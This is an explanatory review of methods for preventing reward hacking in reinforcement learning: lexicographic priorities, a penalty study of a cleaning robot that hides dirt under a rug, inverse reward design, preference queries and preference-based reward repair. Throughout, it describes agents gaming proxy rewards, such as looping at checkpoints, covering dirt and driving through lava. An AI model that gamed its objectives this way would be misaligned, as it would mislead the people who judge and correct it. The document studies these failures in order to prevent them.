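A designer who doesn't know which limits are achievable can rank the rewards by priority instead. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train agents to maximise the most important reward first. Among the policies that do this equally well, the agent then maximises the second reward, and so on down the ranking.

If the delivery robot's objective puts delivery strictly ahead of the checkpoint, run A beats run B whatever the checkpoint is worth, because run B never delivers. This ranking stays correct however long the battery lasts. Strict priority also removes the incentive to collect extra checkpoint passes before delivering, since discounting makes a later delivery worth less.

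Strict priority fails when people would accept a small loss on the first reward for a large gain on the second. If avoiding crashes comes first for a self-driving car, the best policy is to stay parked, because every drive carries some risk. Progress would matter only between policies with exactly the same crash risk.

In practice, the learning method needs some tolerance, because its estimates are never exact. It keeps a separate estimate of the return for each reward. In each state, it keeps every action whose first return is within a tolerance τ of the best, and then uses the second reward to choose among them. Skalse and colleagues prove that this leads to the right policy if, among other conditions, τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the returns of any two actions. They call this condition "quite strong", since a designer generally can't know that difference beforehand.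 (As printed, the condition also rules out exact ties, although the second reward matters only when actions tie on the first. It presumably means the smallest difference above zero.)

With a larger tolerance, the loss on the first reward can reach τ/(1 − γ), because the tolerance applies to every decision. Suppose γ is 0.999 and the agent could earn 10 by going to its goal now. Postponing the goal by one step reduces the value of that reward by only 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.02, postponing it always counts as good enough, so an agent that can collect a sub-goal on every step will stay in the endless loop and never reach the goal, even if no weight is set too high.

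Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that some earlier methods for strict priority could fail to reach the goal. *LPPG-RL* (2025) points out that searching through ordinary weights instead, for a policy that respects the priorities, takes a lot of computation as the number of objectives grows.

### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

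A designer who already knows how an agent cheats can use constrained reinforcement learning to limit the cheating directly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests this on a simulated robot in a five-by-five grid with four units of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up one unit at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy score is the number of squares that a cheap sensor doesn't detect as dirty, up to a maximum of 24. The true reward is the number of units the robot delivers to the bin.

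The proxy scores hiding dirt and cleaning it almost equally. On 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered the dirt averaged a proxy score of 24.0 and delivered nothing, while one that cleaned it up averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units.

Osei trained one robot on the proxy alone and another on the proxy with a penalty of 2 for each unit of dirt it covered and each unit it was still carrying at the end of the episode. Covering a unit raises the proxy score by only 1, so the penalty makes covering dirt a net loss.

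| | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |

The penalty was a fixed weight that Osei set by hand, not a multiplier that training adjusted. What makes the study more than another example of tuning is an exact identity:

proxy gain = true reward + cost

The proxy gain is the rise in the proxy score over the episode, and the cost is the number of units covered or still held by the robot at the end. The identity holds because every unit that stops looking dirty ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot. If a program ended the episode or blocked the relevant actions once the cost reached *K*, the true reward would be at least the proxy gain minus *K*. Osei did not test such a cap, and it would guarantee nothing useful for a robot that clears no dirt.

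The published totals do not entirely fit this account. In them, the corrected robot has a proxy gain of 3, a true reward of 2 and a cost of 1, so it must have picked up one unit without delivering it, although according to the text it abandoned none. The other robot starts with 20 squares that look clean and finishes with a score of 23, which implies a gain of 3, but its published gain is 2.

The evidence for the remedy is also limited. Both robots trained on a single layout, and the corrected one trained for 800 episodes rather than 500. It also learned from 20 demonstrations of cleaning without the exploits, which made up half of each batch of training data. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its true reward fell back towards that of the uncorrected robot, so the penalty alone was apparently not enough. Osei also had to know both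 exploits in advance to write the penalty.

### The written reward as evidence

A designer who cannot list the exploits can usually say in which settings they expected the reward function to work. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this information by treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. They assume that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training setting:

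probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing the written reward. Bayes' rule then turns this assumption into a probability for each possible true reward. If two possible true rewards would lead to the same behaviour in the training setting, the written reward gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

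Suppose the delivery robot's designer chose a checkpoint weight of 4 after testing with the seven-step battery. The robot would have delivered in those tests at any weight from 0 to 4.48, so the designer's intended weight can't be determined from the results. Once the battery no longer runs out, looping endlessly earns more than delivering at a weight of 4, but it earns nothing at a weight of 0. A cautious robot can judge each plan by its lowest return across this range of weights. Delivering earns at least 5.90 and looping may earn 0, so the robot delivers.

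Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target, covering those three kinds of terrain but forgetting lava, which makes up 5% of the squares in the test maps. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive straight through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design treats the right weight for lava as unknown, because it can't be inferred from the training maps, and plans cautiously to avoid it.

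Another version imitates the racing game, where points and winning were correlated until the boat found the lagoon. In training, two sensors give matching readings for every kind of terrain. In the test maps, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. A robot that follows the written reward literally could go to these lava squares, but the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors read as the target.

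In both versions, inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that touched lava. It also worked when the robot had no indicator for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things it hasn't seen before, such as a pot of gold. The method needs a list of possible rewards that contains something close to the true one, and they considered only rewards that are weighted sums. The experiments used weights that were random or chosen by the researchers, and no human designers took part.

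In a follow-up with human participants, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write a separate reward for each environment. A program then combined these rewards, treating each as independent evidence. Across a grid task with 30 participants and a robot-arm task with 60, this took 51.4% less time on average than finding one reward for all environments. It also reduced the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour in new environments by 69.8%. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, so the study does not cover the harder job of deciding what good behaviour is.

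### Cutting the space of possible weights

People can also determine the weights by answering questions about them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method in which every answer rules out some of the possible weights.

With two weights, the method can be shown on a graph. The horizontal axis is the delivery weight and the vertical axis is the checkpoint weight, assuming neither is negative. Only their ratio matters, so each possible reward function is a direction from the origin, ranging from 0°, where only deliveries count, to 90°, where only the checkpoint counts.

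Suppose a person prefers one delivery to one pass through the checkpoint. The delivery weight must then be at least as large as the checkpoint weight, which rules out every direction above 45°. If the person also prefers five deliveries to twelve passes, a pass is worth at most 5/12 of a delivery, and only the directions below about 23° remain. Each well-chosen question roughly halves the remaining range.

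With a delivery worth 10, these two answers put the checkpoint weight below 4.2, which is safe for the seven-step battery. If the person keeps choosing deliveries, two more answers bring the weight below 1, which is safe even for a battery that never runs out.

With three or more weights, the possible directions form a region on the surface of a sphere, and each answer slices off part of it. To choose the next question, a program finds a point near the centre of the remaining region and makes up two outcomes whose comparison cuts through that point. The number of questions needed is

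O(*n* log(*nR*/ε))

where *n* is the number of weights, *R* is the size of the starting region and ε is the acceptable error. Ignoring the logarithm, the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of weights. Halving the acceptable error adds a number of questions proportional to *n*, instead of doubling the total. By comparison, trying seven values for each of eight weights, as Roy and colleagues did for up to three, would take 5.8 million training runs.

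Shi and Knox present no experiments, and the bound depends on correct answers. Each question divides the region of weights that are still possible, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that contradictions can't reveal a mistake. If a person answers the first question wrongly, the method permanently rules out the right weights, and later answers settle on the nearest weights that remain.

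The method also requires a complete list of reward terms. To derive it, Shi and Knox have the designer list objectives and ask why each one matters until only fundamental ones remain. "Avoid traffic", for example, becomes "minimise time". For the delivery robot, these questions would correctly replace passing the checkpoint with delivering the parcel.

A program then chooses the cheapest set of measurements that accounts for these objectives. It may replace an outcome with its causes, which can bring the sub-goal back. If the designer's diagram shows the checkpoint as the only cause of a delivery, and the checkpoint is cheaper to measure, the program will reward the checkpoint and leave out deliveries, an omission that later questions about the weights cannot correct.

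### Preference-Based Reward Repair

A missing term matters less if a program can add corrections anywhere in the reward function. *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, or PBRR, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* introduces, keeps the hand-written proxy and adds a learned correction *g*:

repaired reward = proxy reward + *g*

The correction is a neural network that can raise or lower the reward for any combination of state, action and next state. PBRR learns it in rounds:

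1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record several runs from this agent and several from a *reference policy*, such as an older controller or an imitation of human behaviour.
3. Ask which run is better in each pair of one agent run and one reference run.
4. Fit the correction to all comparisons so far, and start again.

Comparisons alone do not determine the correction. At a checkpoint weight of 5, the delivery robot's proxy ranks the loop above the delivery. If a person prefers the delivery, the program could restore the order by raising the reward for delivering or by lowering the reward for looping. PBRR lowers the loop, because hand-written rewards more often overrate bad behaviour than underrate good behaviour. Its training loss, the quantity that the fitting process minimises, has three parts:

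- a standard term for how badly the repaired reward predicts the comparisons;
- a penalty on any correction to either run in pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly;
- a penalty on any correction to the preferred run in pairs that the original proxy ranked wrongly.

The loss puts no extra penalty on changing the rewards in the worse run of a wrongly ranked pair, so most of the correction is made to those rewards. For the delivery robot, a penalty of about 0.5 for stepping back from the checkpoint towards the depot would be enough to rank run A above run B. The next agent might then loop on the far side of the checkpoint, and lowering the reward for that would take another round of comparisons. The loss's two extra penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the program can also raise rewards if that fits the data better.

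The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Visiting a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Imitates a few runs of a human-driver model | 361 |
| Blood glucose | Rewards low cost, not health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
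| Pandemic policy | Ignores political cost | Imitates real government policies | 6,241 |

The main alternative learned the whole reward function from comparisons, without the proxy. To strengthen it, the researchers also gave it runs from the reference policy. After two rounds, PBRR's agents were clearly better in three tasks and about equal in traffic. By then, PBRR had used 722 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks, 3,042 in the glucose task and 12,482 in the pandemic task.

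PBRR was also more stable than the method that started from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, that method had learned to reward every visit to a tomato, although only the first visit waters it. Its agent stayed at a single tomato, an error the researchers compare to confusing means with ends. The learned reward allowed the same kind of loop as a badly chosen hand-set weight.

By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat every competing method on all four tasks. The researchers later increased the number of training runs per method from three to nine. In every task except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each competitor in at least one round, and no competitor was significantly better than PBRR after the first comparisons.

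PBRR also beat Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for departing from a reference policy, even though the penalty's form and strength were chosen using the true reward. The penalty did worse because the reference policies were poor, and staying close to them limited how well an agent could do. PBRR uses the reference policy only for comparison, and its agents outperformed that policy in all four tasks.

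Both parts of the method mattered. With the standard loss alone, the program raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the next agent copied those actions instead of looking for better ones. A competing method learned a correction without the reference policy. In the tomato task, its agents always headed for the sprinkler, so the comparisons showed only that watering more tomatoes on the way was better. The method never learned about the tomatoes elsewhere in the grid.

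PBRR can get stuck, but it can also succeed quickly. In a small example, an agent chooses once among many options. The proxy rates a bad option highest and the truly best option second, and the reference policy picks a mediocre option that is better than the bad one. A single comparison between the bad and mediocre options lowers the proxy's rating of the bad one, and the agent switches to the best option. With *n* options, comparing random pairs would take *n*/2 comparisons on average to do the same.

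Suppose the proxy's second choice is better than the reference but not the best. The agent moves to it, and people prefer it to the reference, as the proxy predicts. Because the comparisons agree with the proxy, it isn't corrected again, and the agent never tries the best option. The theory allows this because it guarantees only that an agent whose behaviour has stopped changing does at least as well as the reference policy. It also assumes error-free comparisons that cover every run the two policies can produce. A variant that deliberately explores has a stronger guarantee in small environments, but the main experiments did not use it.

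In further tests, replacing PBRR's reference policy with a random one made little difference, so varied behaviour in the reference seems to matter more than good behaviour. PBRR also worked with proxies that underrated good behaviour, though it needed more comparisons in the tomato task. When the researchers replaced the proxy in the tomato task with a random neural network, PBRR did not reach near-best performance. They recommend learning the reward from scratch in that case.

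The comparisons raise more serious doubts. A program generated all of them from the true reward, with some random errors. In the tomato task, slightly more noise did no harm, but doubling the noise lowered performance. With doubled noise, the program judged a pair correctly only 75% of the time if it had previously judged that pair correctly 90% of the time. Human judges might be even less accurate. In the glucose task, each comparison covers 1,920 steps of five minutes, so a person would have to compare two records of nearly a week each, 1,521 times per round.

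Training agents for longer on a repaired reward is not always safe. When the researchers trained new agents for longer than they had during the repair, the pandemic agents improved, but the glucose agents eventually got worse.

### What each method needs

The methods differ mainly in what the designer has to supply:

| Method | What the designer must supply | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
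| Constraints | A measurable cost and an achievable limit | Training collapses, or the agent meets the limits and ignores the task |
| Strict priority | An order that people would keep at any price | The agent gives up large gains to avoid tiny losses |
| Osei's penalties | A complete list of exploits | The agent uses an exploit that is not on the list |
| Inverse reward design | The right terms and the settings the designer had in mind | The true reward is not among the possibilities |
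| Shi and Knox's questions | A complete list of terms and correct answers | One wrong answer permanently excludes the right weights |
| PBRR | An informative proxy, fairly reliable comparisons and a reference policy that behaves differently from the agent | The corrections are wrong, or stop too early |

The choice therefore depends on what the designer can measure. Even without knowing about the lagoon, the racing boat's designers could have required the boat to finish 99% of its races, because a program can check whether a boat has finished. The cleaning robot's sensor doesn't register deliveries, so Osei had to penalize the known exploits instead.

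Shi and Knox's questions would help with the boat only if finishing the race were one of the reward terms, since no weights on targets alone can favour finishing over circling. PBRR would not need that term, because its correction can lower the reward for circling directly. But it relies on reference runs that people prefer to circling, such as ordinary laps, and steering the boat at random might never produce one.
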